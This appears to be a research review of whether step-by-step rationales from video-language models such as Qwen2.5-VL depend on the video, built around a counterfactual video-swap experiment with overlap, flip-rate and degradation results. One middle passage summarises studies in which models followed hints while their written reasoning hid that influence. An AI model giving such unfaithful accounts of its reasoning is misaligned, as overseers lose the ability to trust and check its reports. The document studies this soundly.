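# Do Chain-of-Thought Rationales in Video-Language Models Depend on the Video? Evidence from Counterfactual Video Swaps

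## What is a forced rationale, and what could it mean for it to depend on the video?

A video-language model is a neural network that takes a video and a written question and replies in text. Users can ask it for the answer alone or ask it to reason step by step first. The reasoning text is called a rationale, or chain of thought. A rationale is forced when the prompt requires written steps, whether or not the question needs them. Requiring written steps began with text-only language models, where it often raises accuracy, and is now routine for models that handle images and video.

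A model can write a rationale that mentions a red car in the fourth frame without having used that frame. The component that writes the rationale learned to write from text, and it can produce a plausible sentence about a red car when the video contains no car. Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026) tested for this in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* by replacing the video with a different one and comparing the two rationales. The conclusions this comparison can support depend on how the model turns frames into words and on which claim about the rationale is being tested.

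### From frames to words

Most current systems have three parts: a vision encoder that turns images into lists of numbers, a connector that converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025, *Video-LMM Post-Training*). These systems process both text and video as tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and a video token represents a small patch of the picture.

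Fan and colleagues ran their experiment on Qwen2.5-VL. Its encoder cuts frames into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, takes consecutive frames in pairs, and merges each block of four neighbouring squares into one token (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*). One token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels across two frames. Fan and colleagues sampled 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and capped the longer side at 448 pixels. For widescreen frames of 448 by 252 pixels, each pair gives 16 × 9 = 144 tokens, so the eight pairs give 1,152 tokens for the entire video, whatever its length. In a 17-minute video, that is about one frame a minute. The model receives nothing from between the sampled frames, so anything a rationale includes about those moments is a guess.

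Video tokens also carry position numbers, which in Qwen2.5-VL track real time. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, instead puts a written timestamp before the tokens (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), and *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method in another model family. When a forced-reasoning prompt requires Qwen2.5-VL to cite a frame, the model has to produce a label that isn't written in its input.

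The language model receives all this as one sequence. In the standard layout, which *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) describes, the video tokens come first and the question follows. The model then writes one token at a time, and each new token can depend on the video, the question and the text the model has already written. The first word of a rationale can therefore depend only on the video and the prompt, while the answer letter at the end can also depend on every word of the rationale.

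*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes this as a product of two probabilities for text models. With a video V, a question Q (including the prompt's instructions), a rationale R and an answer A, the same split is

p(R, A | V, Q) = p(R | V, Q) × p(A | R, V, Q).

The first factor describes how the model writes the rationale, and the second describes how it chooses the answer. V appears in both because the model can still access the video tokens after it finishes the rationale. Information from the frames can therefore affect the answer without appearing in the written steps.

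### Video-MME and the two prompts

The questions in the experiment come from *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 900 YouTube videos. The videos are short (under 2 minutes), medium (4 to 15 minutes) or long (30 to 60 minutes). Annotators watched each video repeatedly and wrote three questions about it, 2,700 in all. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover 12 task types, including action recognition, counting and temporal reasoning. For example, one question asks what two Spider-Men are doing in the video. The options are eating cakes, fighting monsters, drinking tea and sleeping, and the correct answer is drinking tea.

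For direct answering, Fan and colleagues gave the question and options and added: "Answer with only the letter (A, B, C, or D)." Video-MME's own standard prompt is nearly the same. For forced reasoning, they kept the question and options and asked for reasoning "in at least 5 numbered steps, citing a frame for each step", with the answer on its own line at the end. They required this both for questions that can be answered from a single frame and for those that require tracking a character across half an hour.

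### Routes to the answer

Under the forced prompt, the video and the question can influence the answer letter in several ways. The video can shape the rationale, which then determines the answer, as readers of a rationale tend to assume. The video can also shape the answer directly, with the rationale as a by-product. Or the wording of the question and its options can shape the rationale, the answer or both, with little influence from the video.

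A direct route from video to answer must exist, because a model that answers without a rationale has no other way to use the video. Kim and colleagues traced this route in a LLaVA model they had fine-tuned on video. They blocked chosen tokens from attending to others and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. In the early-to-middle layers, information passed from the video tokens to the question tokens, and in the middle-to-late layers it passed from there to the position where the answer begins. The model also combined information across frames without writing any reasoning, since blocking exchange between frames in the first half of the network reduced accuracy on items it had previously got right by 18.0% to 60.8%, depending on the task.

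Models can also answer many questions from the text alone, even on Video-MME, whose makers tried to prevent this. They gave the questions without the videos to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and sent back for revision any that it could answer. Gemini's final score without video was below 15%, which is below chance, as one would expect when the questions were filtered against that model. Other models do much better. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports 45.0% on Video-MME for GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model that received no video. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL with no frames reached about 42% with 32 billion parameters (on 300 questions) and 37% with 7 billion (on 396). The answer options contribute to these scores. On the *Moment-Video* (2026) benchmark, which covers very brief events, six models without the video scored only 1.31% to 11.01% on open-ended questions and did better on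 multiple choice, where options allow elimination.

The dominant route can differ between tasks, even within one model. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced text models' written reasoning with random reasoning and checked whether their answers got worse. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition, where the written steps made almost no difference. A rationale's role is therefore unlikely to be the same across all 12 of Video-MME's task types.

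### Four claims that come apart

To say that a rationale "uses the video" can mean at least four things, and a different comparison bears on each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent | The rationale changes when the visual input changes | Rationales for the same question with two different videos |
| Grounded | What the rationale says is true of the video | Each statement against the frames |
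| Faithful | The model really computes the answer from what the rationale says or cites | Answers before and after someone alters the rationale or the cited evidence |
| Useful | Answers are right more often than under direct answering | Accuracy under both prompts on the same questions |

In an invented example, a video shows a cook softening onions in a pan and then adding garlic. The question is what goes into the pan after the onions, and the options are garlic, tomatoes, stock and cream. Under the forced prompt, the model writes that an early frame shows onions on a green board, that a later frame shows a cook in a striped apron tipping in chopped tomatoes, and that the answer is tomatoes. The board and the apron are in the video, and a video of another kitchen would have yielded other details. The rationale is therefore input-dependent, but it is not grounded, because nobody in the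 video adds tomatoes.

Suppose instead that the rationale correctly reports garlic and the model answers garlic. The rationale is now grounded, but garlic follows onions in so many recipes that the model may have chosen its answer from the question alone. An experimenter could check by changing "garlic" to "tomatoes" in the rationale and letting the model answer again. If it still picks garlic, the original rationale was probably not faithful, however accurate its description. If it switches to tomatoes, there is better evidence that the rationale was faithful, but the rationale may still not have been useful, because the model might have answered garlic without it. Usefulness is averaged over many questions, and even a rationale full of false details can add to it if the model then picks the right option where direct answering would have picked a wrong one.

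Even among the first two claims, one can hold without the other. A rationale made of sentences like "The opening frames introduce the setting," which is true of almost any video, would be grounded without being input-dependent. Usage in the literature also blurs the distinction. Fan and colleagues write of "grounded" reasoning, but their video swap measures input dependence, and they did not check each statement in the rationales against the frames.

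### The boilerplate hypothesis

The strongest objection to a forced rationale is that it does not depend on the input at all. Fan and colleagues call this the "boilerplate-chain" null. Under this null, the rationale stays largely the same when the video changes, so in the notation above, p(R | V, Q) is nearly p(R | Q). Token overlap between the rationales for two different videos (the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in either) is close to 1.0, and the final letter rarely changes. Forced reasoning can still shift the answer away from what direct answering would give.

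Both halves can be true because the answer letter depends on everything before it. Five numbered steps of stock phrasing can therefore change the answer even if they contain nothing about this particular video. Fan and colleagues call these format effects. A researcher who saw only that answers changed under the forced prompt might credit visual reasoning for a change caused by the format of the reply.

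The hypothesis was worth taking seriously because models can write convincing visual descriptions without any visual input. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the visual input from visual question answering and found that models described an image that would support their chosen answer, in terms not noticeably different from descriptions of real input. This finding leaves open whether models also invent descriptions when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which studies still images, notes that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a response given with the image used it, so the study compares responses with and without the image and treats the result as a proxy.

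Work on text-only models suggested the same thing, though less directly. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that pushed them towards a particular answer. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the models' answers shifted towards it, but their rationales gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples' influence.

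Lanham and colleagues then altered the rationales on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each rationale off after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. The rationale changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. When they inserted mistakes instead, the tasks ranked in nearly the same order. Replacing the rationale with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that extra computation alone explains the benefit. How much the answers depended on the rationale also did not predict how much it improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second only to algebra in dependence, yet its accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%. Lanham and colleagues add that they could not independently observe the model's real process, so each test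 can rule out one kind of failure but none can certify that a rationale is faithful.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, by adding hints about the answer to the questions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions may have been too easy to require a written rationale, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful without naming the hint. Rates also vary widely with the model and the method of counting. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models had followed a misleading hint, and found no acknowledgement of the hint in either the reasoning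 or the answer in 11.8% of them.

These text studies all concern the second factor in the formula, the step from rationale to answer, whereas the boilerplate hypothesis is about the first. A model could settle on its answer early and then write a justification full of detail from the actual video. That rationale would be unfaithful but would still depend entirely on the input. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 18 models working on still images, which tended to commit to an answer within the first steps and then reinforce it. In another test on four models, misleading text pulled answers away from what the image supported, but the longer rationales of the reasoning-trained models could still look visually grounded.

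To support the hypothesis itself, Fan and colleagues cite only unpublished observations of small models answering questions about still images. They put no quantitative weight on these observations, and they had none for video.

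## How does swapping the video test a rationale?

Fan and colleagues tested the boilerplate hypothesis on video by changing only the visual input. The model answers a question under the forced prompt with the right video, then answers it again under the same prompt with a different video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a score does not show which evidence a model used, so accuracy alone could not have shown whether the hypothesis was true.

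### The procedure

The experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues ran the smaller model with 16-bit numbers. They compressed the larger model's weights to 4 bits, which saves memory but makes the weights less precise, and kept its vision component at full precision. Both models used greedy decoding, outputting the highest-scoring token at every step instead of drawing at random from the likely ones.

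The larger model answered 120 questions and the smaller one 180, spread across Video-MME's 12 task types. A rate near 50% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points for the larger model and 7 for the smaller. The models also differ in numerical precision and answered different numbers of questions, so a gap between their results may not be due to size.

For each question, the model first answered with the right video and the forced prompt, which requires a last line of the form "Answer: X". Fan and colleagues then replaced the video with one drawn at random from the other videos with the same task type, preferring those in the same length category. The model answered again with only the video changed. They drew only one replacement per question, so they could not measure how much the result for a given question depends on which video was drawn.

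Video-MME assigns task types to questions, so two videos match on task type if each has, for example, a question about recognising an action. Their subjects can still differ. For the question about what two Spider-Men are doing, the replacement video showed a baseball game. None of the four answer options fits that video, and the prompt includes no fifth option for rejecting them all.

### Three measures

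Token overlap, the share of distinct words that two rationales have in common, is also known as the Jaccard index. If A is the set of distinct words in one rationale and B the set in the other,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap score is 1 when the two vocabularies are identical and 0 when they share no words. Before counting, Fan and colleagues lowercased the text, deleted the final answer line, and removed common English function words and fillers such as "video", "frame", "image" and "shows". They did not reduce words to their stems, so "cup" and "cups" count as different words.

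In an invented example, a question asks what a cook adds to a pan after the onions. With the right video, the rationale reads, "The cook softens onions in a pan, then adds sliced garlic." Filtering leaves seven words: cook, softens, onions, pan, adds, sliced and garlic. With a replacement video filmed in a garage, the rationale reads, "There is no cook, pan or onions, only a mechanic changing a lorry tyre." Filtering again leaves seven words, three of which (cook, pan and onions) also appear in the first rationale. The union has 7 + 7 − 3 = 11 words, so J = 3/11, or 0.27. All three shared words come from the question. Some overlap is therefore not evidence of stock phrasing, because two rationales for the same question tend to reuse its words.

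Overlap is also a poor guide to meaning. "The man opens the red door" and "The man closes the red door" score 0.6, although they contradict each other. Length also affects the score, since J cannot exceed the size of the smaller vocabulary divided by the size of the larger. A refusal with 25 distinct words scores at most 0.25 against a rationale with 100, even if the rationale contains every word in the refusal.

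The flip rate compares the answer letters:

flip rate = pairs with two different letters / pairs in which both responses yield a letter.

Label retention compares the letter given for the wrong video with the answer key for the right one:

label retention = questions where the model, shown the wrong video, gives the originally correct letter / all questions.

The share of answers retained is out of the full 120 or 180, and a response that yields no letter counts as not retained. Fan and colleagues computed the same share with the right video, where it equals accuracy, and reported how much it dropped with the swapped video.

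Retention does not measure accuracy when the video is wrong, because the original answer key does not apply to the replacement. "Drinking tea" does not describe a baseball match, and a model that still picks it has probably relied on the text or guessed. The best response is to reject all four options, but doing so lowers retention. The 25% chance level is not a meaningful baseline either. A model that rejected all the options every time would score 0%, while one that ignored the video and answered from the text could score well above 25%, as both models did when they received no frames.

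Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty when they trained models on mirrored and reversed videos. The right answer for an altered video might not be among the options, so they added "None of the above". A 4-billion-parameter model trained without this option scored 65.9% on their own test of paired videos, compared with 70.3% when trained with it.

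### How a refusal can become an answer

The flip rate and label retention depend on a program that extracts a letter from free text, and Fan and colleagues used two versions of it. The strict scorer looks for a letter in three places: after a tag such as "Answer:"; at the start of a line, before a bracket, full stop or colon; and alone at the end of the response. The permissive scorer checks the same places and, if it finds nothing, takes the last standalone A, B, C or D anywhere in the text.

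This fallback accepts answers such as "The best choice is C, drinking tea", which the strict scorer misses, but it also turns refusals into answers. When the 32B model was shown the baseball match, it wrote that none of the options A, B, C or D applied and ended with "Answer: None of the above options apply." The strict scorer finds no letter in this, but the permissive scorer takes D as the answer because D comes last in the list. The model had correctly answered C with the right video, so the permissive scorer records a flip. If the original answer had been D, it would have recorded the same refusal as no change.

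Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a letter when shown the right videos. When shown the replacements, it gives a letter for 60 questions and refuses the other 40. Of the 60 letters, 36 differ from the original answers, so the strict flip rate is 36/60 = 60%. If the permissive scorer reads all 40 refusals as D, and the model originally answered D on 10 of those questions, the other 30 count as flips and the permissive flip rate is (36 + 30)/100 = 66%. Permissive retention also rises, because every refusal on a question whose correct answer is D counts as retained.

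Refusals were common enough for this to matter, since the strict scorer found no letter in just over half of the 32B model's responses to wrong videos. Fan and colleagues think the strict scorer separates refusals from answers more cleanly, but it can also fail. If a refusal had no answer tag and rejected the options one by one on separate lines, the scorer could mistake the "A)" at the start of a line for an answer. They report results under both scorers and have not checked either against Video-MME's official evaluator.

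### What each hypothesis predicts

The first row of the table gives the predictions of the boilerplate hypothesis. In the other rows, the video may influence the rationale, the answer or both.

| Hypothesis | Token overlap | Flip rate | Label retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the rationale nor the answer depends on the video | Near 1.0 | Near 0% | Close to accuracy with the right video |
| The rationale depends on the video, but the answer depends on the text alone | Low | Near 0% | Close to accuracy with the right video |
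| Both depend on the video | Low | High | Well below accuracy with the right video |
| The rationale is stock text, but the answer depends on the video | Near 1.0 | High | Well below accuracy with the right video |

If a model picked one of the four letters uniformly and independently each time, its two letters would match with probability 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1/4, so the flip rate would be 75%. The rate would be slightly lower if the model chose one letter more often than the others. For example, choosing A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% gives 1 − (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 72%. A flip rate near 75% is therefore what we would expect if the two letters were unrelated, and it does not show that the model understood either video. The observed rates, between 59% and 67%, could arise if the model keeps its letter on questions it can answer from the text and changes it on many of the others.

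A swap can also have little or no effect on accuracy, at least with still images. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) studies models that answer questions about pathology slides. Replacing the slide with the wrong one made no detectable difference to SlideChat's accuracy and only a small difference to WSI-LLaVA's.

### What greedy decoding leaves open

With greedy decoding, low overlap between the two rationales cannot be the result of random word choice. The model should produce the same text again given the same input, hardware and settings, so any difference must come from the change of video. However, the rationale could change without the model detecting anything different in the scene, because each word depends on the words before it, and a slight disturbance that changes one early word can alter everything after it.

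Even a very small disturbance can change a model's output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran text-only models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs diverged, depending on the model and test. The divergences were concentrated at steps where the top two candidates for the next token were almost tied, so rounding could decide between them. Changing the format switched 19% of one 3-billion-parameter model's answers to a set of maths problems between right and wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy output can also vary with the type and number of processors and with how many prompts the system handles at once.

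If rounding can redirect a response, replacing every video token can too, even when the new frames are irrelevant to the step the model is writing. We therefore can't interpret an overlap of 0.2 without knowing how much overlap remains after an irrelevant change. Rewording the prompt, sampling repeatedly, or asking another question about the same video could provide that baseline, but Fan and colleagues ran none of these controls. The closest substitute is a separate condition in which they shuffled the frames of the correct video.

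Rewording the prompt while keeping the video would show how sensitive the rationale is to changes that should not matter, and would provide a baseline for the flip rate. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, paraphrasing the question changed 8% to 23% of answers across four systems, with no detectable effect on accuracy. *PSF-Med* (2026), which also studies medical images, found that the share of answers that changed under paraphrase varied 11-fold between models, so each model would need its own baseline.

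Repeated sampling would show how much the wording varies when the video and prompt stay the same. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared greedy and sampled answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smaller of the two models in the swap experiment, on 60 questions about still images. Answers to the same question about the same image had an overlap of only 0.33 on content words. When they restricted sampling to the top-scoring token at each step, which should reproduce the greedy answer, overlap reached only 0.75, a shortfall they attribute to ties and near-ties. The overlaps in the video swap were 0.12 and 0.14, well below 0.33, which suggests that the video affected more than the choice of wording. But the comparison is loose, because Bendre and colleagues counted pieces of words and used open-ended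 answers without numbered steps.

Models given identical evidence can share even fewer words. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models from different companies score transcripts of corporate earnings calls and justify each score. Average word overlap between justifications of the same score for the same transcript ranged from 0.15 to 0.31, depending on what the models were scoring. These figures are not a baseline for the swap, because two different models usually differ in style more than two outputs from one model do. A meaning-based measure gave higher similarities for the same justifications, from 0.41 to 0.73, and would be a useful addition to word counts.

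Asking another question about the same video would separate the words that come from the question from those that come from the frames. Word overlap could be compared between rationales that share only a question, rationales that share only a video, and rationales that share neither. If rationales that share only a video overlapped no more than those that share neither, the frames would be contributing little to the wording. Video-MME already has three questions for each video, so this control would need no new data.

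### From similar images to near-identical videos

Earlier research used a similar swap with still images. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) wanted to stop models from relying on common answers. In the dataset they started from, "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". For each question, they showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Other workers then supplied the new answer. When they tested models trained with the old data on the new pairs, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

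Fan and colleagues' swap doesn't require the question to make sense for the replacement video, or anyone to supply a new correct answer. That makes the test easy to run, but also easy to pass. The rationale only has to change when a video of a tea party is replaced with one of a baseball match, and a general impression of the scene is enough for that.

Near-identical videos with opposite answers are a harder test. *TempCompass* (2024) uses videos with the same static content that differ in one respect involving time, for example by playing a clip backwards or joining two clips in the opposite order. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) collects 55,000 examples in which each question comes with two similar videos that have opposite answers. A model earns credit only if it answers correctly for both.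 The best open model tested scored 40.2%, against 25% for random guessing and 92.9% for people.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes guessing harder still by adding a second question to each pair of videos. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. A model must answer both questions correctly for both videos, so guessing between two options each time succeeds (1/2)⁴ = 6.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of more than 20 models tested, solved 48.2% of the 600 cases, while people solved 98.2%.

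Replacing the whole video cannot show whether a model misses changes in the direction of motion or the order of events. Du, Liu and colleagues built DyBench, a set of 1,507 video pairs, around these two features. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smaller model in the swap experiment, answered correctly for 76.0% of the original videos, and its overall accuracy of 64.5% implies about 53% on the altered versions. It answered correctly for both videos in only 44.1% of pairs, so it often misses changes in direction or order.

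Researchers can also generate such pairs artificially. Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, started from a single frame and synthesised several clips in which different actions follow. They call a model's response "blind" when

p(A | V⁺, Q) ≈ p(A | V⁻, Q),

where V⁺ is the video that fits the answer A and V⁻ is one that does not. This resembles the boilerplate hypothesis, with the answer in place of the rationale. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than counting flipped letters, because a model's confidence in an answer can fall from 90% to 50% without the letter changing.

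These benchmarks score only answers, and token overlap would be a poor way to extend them to rationales. Good rationales for the two cup videos should agree about the person, the cup and the room, and differ only on whether the person shakes the cup or holds it still. High overlap would then be a sign of success, as long as the rationales differed on the detail that decides the answer.

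## What happened to the rationales when the video was swapped or degraded?

Swapping the video changed most of what the models wrote. The overlap between the two rationales was 0.140 for the 32B model and 0.119 for the 7B model, where the boilerplate hypothesis predicts a value near 1.0. Most of the answer letters changed as well. Fan and colleagues report these counts:

| | 32B, permissive | 32B, strict | 7B, permissive | 7B, strict |
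|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-video responses with a readable letter | 117 of 120 | 57 of 120 | 178 of 180 | 162 of 180 |
| Flips, among pairs with two readable letters | 78 of 116 (67.2%) | 31 of 49 (63.3%) | 106 of 177 (59.9%) | 95 of 160 (59.4%) |
| Originally correct letter, right video | 60.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| Originally correct letter, wrong video | 30.0% | 15.0% | 28.9% | 25.6% |

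The flip rate barely depends on the scorer, although the strict figure for the 32B model is based on only 49 pairs and has a margin of error of about 13 points. Label retention falls by roughly half in three of the four columns. In the fourth, the 32B model under strict scoring, it falls by almost three-quarters because of how that model responded to videos that didn't fit the question.

Texts can have low overlap simply because they are short, so Fan and colleagues checked the lengths. With the right videos, the forced responses averaged 251 words for the 32B model and 116 for the 7B model, long enough to share many stock phrases. But the check didn't cover the responses to wrong videos. Many of the 32B model's were brief refusals, which lower its average overlap. The 7B model seldom refused, so its average of 0.119 is easier to interpret.

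### When no option fits the video

In the Spider-Men question, each of the 32B model's responses fits the video it received. Its rationale for the right video describes two Spider-Men sitting at a table, one of them holding a teapot and a cup, and then one pouring tea. Its refusal for the baseball match mentions Spider-Men, cakes, monsters and tea only to report that they are absent. The responses were 149 and 49 words long, with an overlap of 0.13. In the shortened versions that Fan and colleagues print, both responses contain "Spider-Men" and "tea", terms that come from the question or its options.

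The strict scorer found no letter in 63 of the 32B model's 120 wrong-video responses, mostly because of refusals like this one. The permissive scorer picked up a stray letter in 60 of the 63 and found nothing in the other three. Fan and colleagues describe the 60 as explicit refusals, but some may be ordinary answers in an unexpected format. The strict scorer also found no letter in 38 of this model's 300 forced responses to the right videos. At that rate, it would find no letter in about 15 of 120 responses even without a swap, so the swap may have caused closer to 50 refusals than 60.

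Counting the stray letters as answers inflates retention. The 32B model kept the originally correct letter on 36 of the 120 questions under permissive scoring, but on only 18 under strict scoring. The other 18 must come from the 60 stray letters, which appeared in responses where the model had probably chosen nothing. Random letters would have matched the answer key about 15 times, so these 18 matches are close to what chance would produce.

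The 7B model gave a strictly readable answer letter in 162 of 180 cases, so it nearly always picked an option even though the video had nothing to do with the question. The 32B model's refusals are a better response to such a video.

Both Qwen2.5-VL models did poorly in a test that explicitly let them decline to answer. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, asked about the order of steps in cooking videos while showing unrelated footage. One of the four options was "None of the above / Cannot determine from the video", and the prompt asked for just the letter. People chose correctly 96.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4%, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored only 17.1% and the 7-billion-parameter version 23.0%.

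The larger Qwen model rejected about half of the wrong videos when it could write freely and about a sixth when it had to reply with a letter. Writing a description first may help a model notice that a video doesn't match the question, a benefit of forced reasoning that wouldn't show up in accuracy on the right videos. But the two experiments also used different questions, videos and numbers of frames. Running the direct prompt on Fan and colleagues' swapped videos, with a fifth option for refusing, would show whether writing the description helps.

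### Degrading the video in steps

A swap replaces correct visual information with incorrect information. To test the effect of only reducing the correct information, Fan and colleagues ran the forced prompt on 96 questions with the 32B model and 144 with the 7B model, degrading the video in stages. They gave the models the right 16 frames in order, then the same frames shuffled, then the middle frame repeated 16 times, and finally 16 black frames. Two other conditions used wrong videos, one with the same task type and one from a different subject area, such as sport instead of general knowledge.

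| Input | 32B accuracy | 32B overlap | 32B flips | 7B accuracy | 7B overlap | 7B flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right video | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0% | 60.4% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Shuffled frames | 57.3% | 0.36 | 37.5% | 58.3% | 0.32 | 26.4% |
| One frame repeated | 45.8% | 0.24 | 54.2% | 43.1% | 0.16 | 52.8% |
| Black frames | 40.6% | 0.24 | 60.4% | 36.8% | 0.15 | 61.8% |
| Wrong video, same task type | 20.8% | 0.14 | 76.0% | 29.2% | 0.13 | 65.3% |
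| Wrong video, different subject area | 24.0% | 0.13 | 72.9% | 29.2% | 0.11 | 61.1% |

Overlap and flips compare each response with the model's own response to the right video, so their values in the first row are fixed by definition. For the wrong videos, "accuracy" means label retention. The flip rates here are shares of all 96 or 144 questions, but the main swap test counted only pairs in which both responses had a readable answer letter, so the rates are not directly comparable.

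Accuracy falls at each of the first four steps in both models. Fan and colleagues tested this ordering with a rank correlation and a permutation test, which measures how often a random ordering would decline as consistently. Four conditions can be arranged in 24 ways, and only one runs from highest to lowest. The one-tailed p-value for a perfect decline is therefore 1/24, or about 0.042, which is the lowest the test can give. Asking ten thousand questions instead of 96 would not lower this minimum, because the test uses only the ranks of the four averages.

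This ordering was one of four primary tests, so Fan and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on. The ordering test had the second-smallest p-value, and its corrected value of 3/24 = 0.125 is not statistically significant, so they report the decline only descriptively. The ranks also don't show how uneven the steps are. For the 32B model, the number of correct answers went from 56 to 55, 44 and 39, so the first step depends on a single question. For the 7B model, it went from 87 to 84, 62 and 53. A paired test on the individual questions would make better use of these data.

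Compared with black frames, the middle frame alone added five correct answers for the 32B model, while the full set of sixteen frames added 17. For the 7B model, the gains were nine and 34. Coverage is a simpler explanation for this gap than motion or the order of events. Sixteen frames show more of a video than one does, and the middle frame of a half-hour film may contain nothing relevant to the question. Fan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that "multi-frame dynamics carry real signal", but shuffling the frames, which disrupts both motion and order, barely reduced the number of correct answers.

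The design of the vision encoder may also help explain why order matters so little. Sethuraman and colleagues inspected the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that tokens from one pair of frames never draw on tokens from another pair, so any comparison between distant moments must happen later, in the language model.

### Shuffling as a baseline for the swap

Shuffling keeps the same 16 frames and barely changes accuracy, but it lowers the overlap from 1.0 to 0.36 and 0.32, about three-quarters of the drop caused by a wrong video. If overlap measured only changes in what the model had seen, shuffling should have lowered it far less.

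Some of the fall in overlap is legitimate because the rationales have to cite frames. If shuffling moves the teapot from the third frame to the eleventh, a correct citation must change too, along with words such as "first" and "later". The overlap measure removes the word "frame" but keeps the number beside it. When a question asks what happened first, the correct answer may also change after shuffling.

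Shuffling also changes the images that reach the language model, because the encoder merges frames in pairs. Sethuraman and colleagues found that the encoder treats the two frames in a pair almost identically, which amounts to averaging them. After shuffling, it averages frames that were not originally adjacent, so the language model receives different blends of the same frames.

Citations can't account for the whole fall in overlap. The measure ignores word order, so if the sentences were the same but reordered, only their labels would stop matching. Much of the rest probably occurs because greedy decoding is sensitive to small disturbances. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that more than 90% of one text model's greedy outputs diverged at 16-bit precision when only the hardware or batch settings changed, compared with 2.2% at 32-bit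 precision.

A model's outputs can differ in wording but have the same content. When Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write programs in two number formats, 26.2% of the program pairs were identical token for token, but 97.6% had the same result when run. Exact identity is a stricter measure than overlap, and the study used text models, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't provide a baseline for video.

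The number of changed answers also needs a baseline for comparison. Shuffling changed 36 of the 32B model's 96 answer letters but lowered the number of correct answers by only one. So one more answer must have changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and any other changes were from one wrong option to another. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) warns that net accuracy in its own shuffling tests can hide opposing changes on individual questions.

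Reordering the answer options, which should make no difference, also changes many answers. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B the options in eight different orders. The selected answer changed on a median of 37% of questions per benchmark. Eight orders allow more chances for a change than one shuffle does, but the result confirms that a flip rate of a quarter or a third can arise without any new visual evidence.

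Shuffling is therefore the fair baseline for the swap. Fan and colleagues instead compare their results with 1.0 and call the difference an order of magnitude. Compared with shuffling, a wrong video of the same task type lowers overlap by a factor of about 2.5 in both models. It also doubles the 32B model's flip rate, from 37.5% to 76.0%, and multiplies the 7B model's by about 2.5. The difference between the two conditions is clearest among the originally correct answers. The 32B model lost one of these with shuffling and 36 with the wrong video, and the 7B model lost three with shuffling and 45 with the wrong video.

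Shuffling is a demanding baseline because it changes some things that a good rationale should report. An edit irrelevant to the question, such as a small change in brightness, would probably leave more of the wording intact and make the effect of the swap look larger. Even so, for these two models, this benchmark and this prompt, the results refute the boilerplate hypothesis that rationales are nearly the same whatever the video.

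A prompt can suppress the influence of the video. Sethuraman and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to its first output token for a real video and for a black one. On a standard measure of divergence, the two distributions differed by 4.27 when the question was open, but by only 0.48 when the prompt suggested the answer in its wording or options. The researchers measured only the first token, so later parts of a response could still differ.

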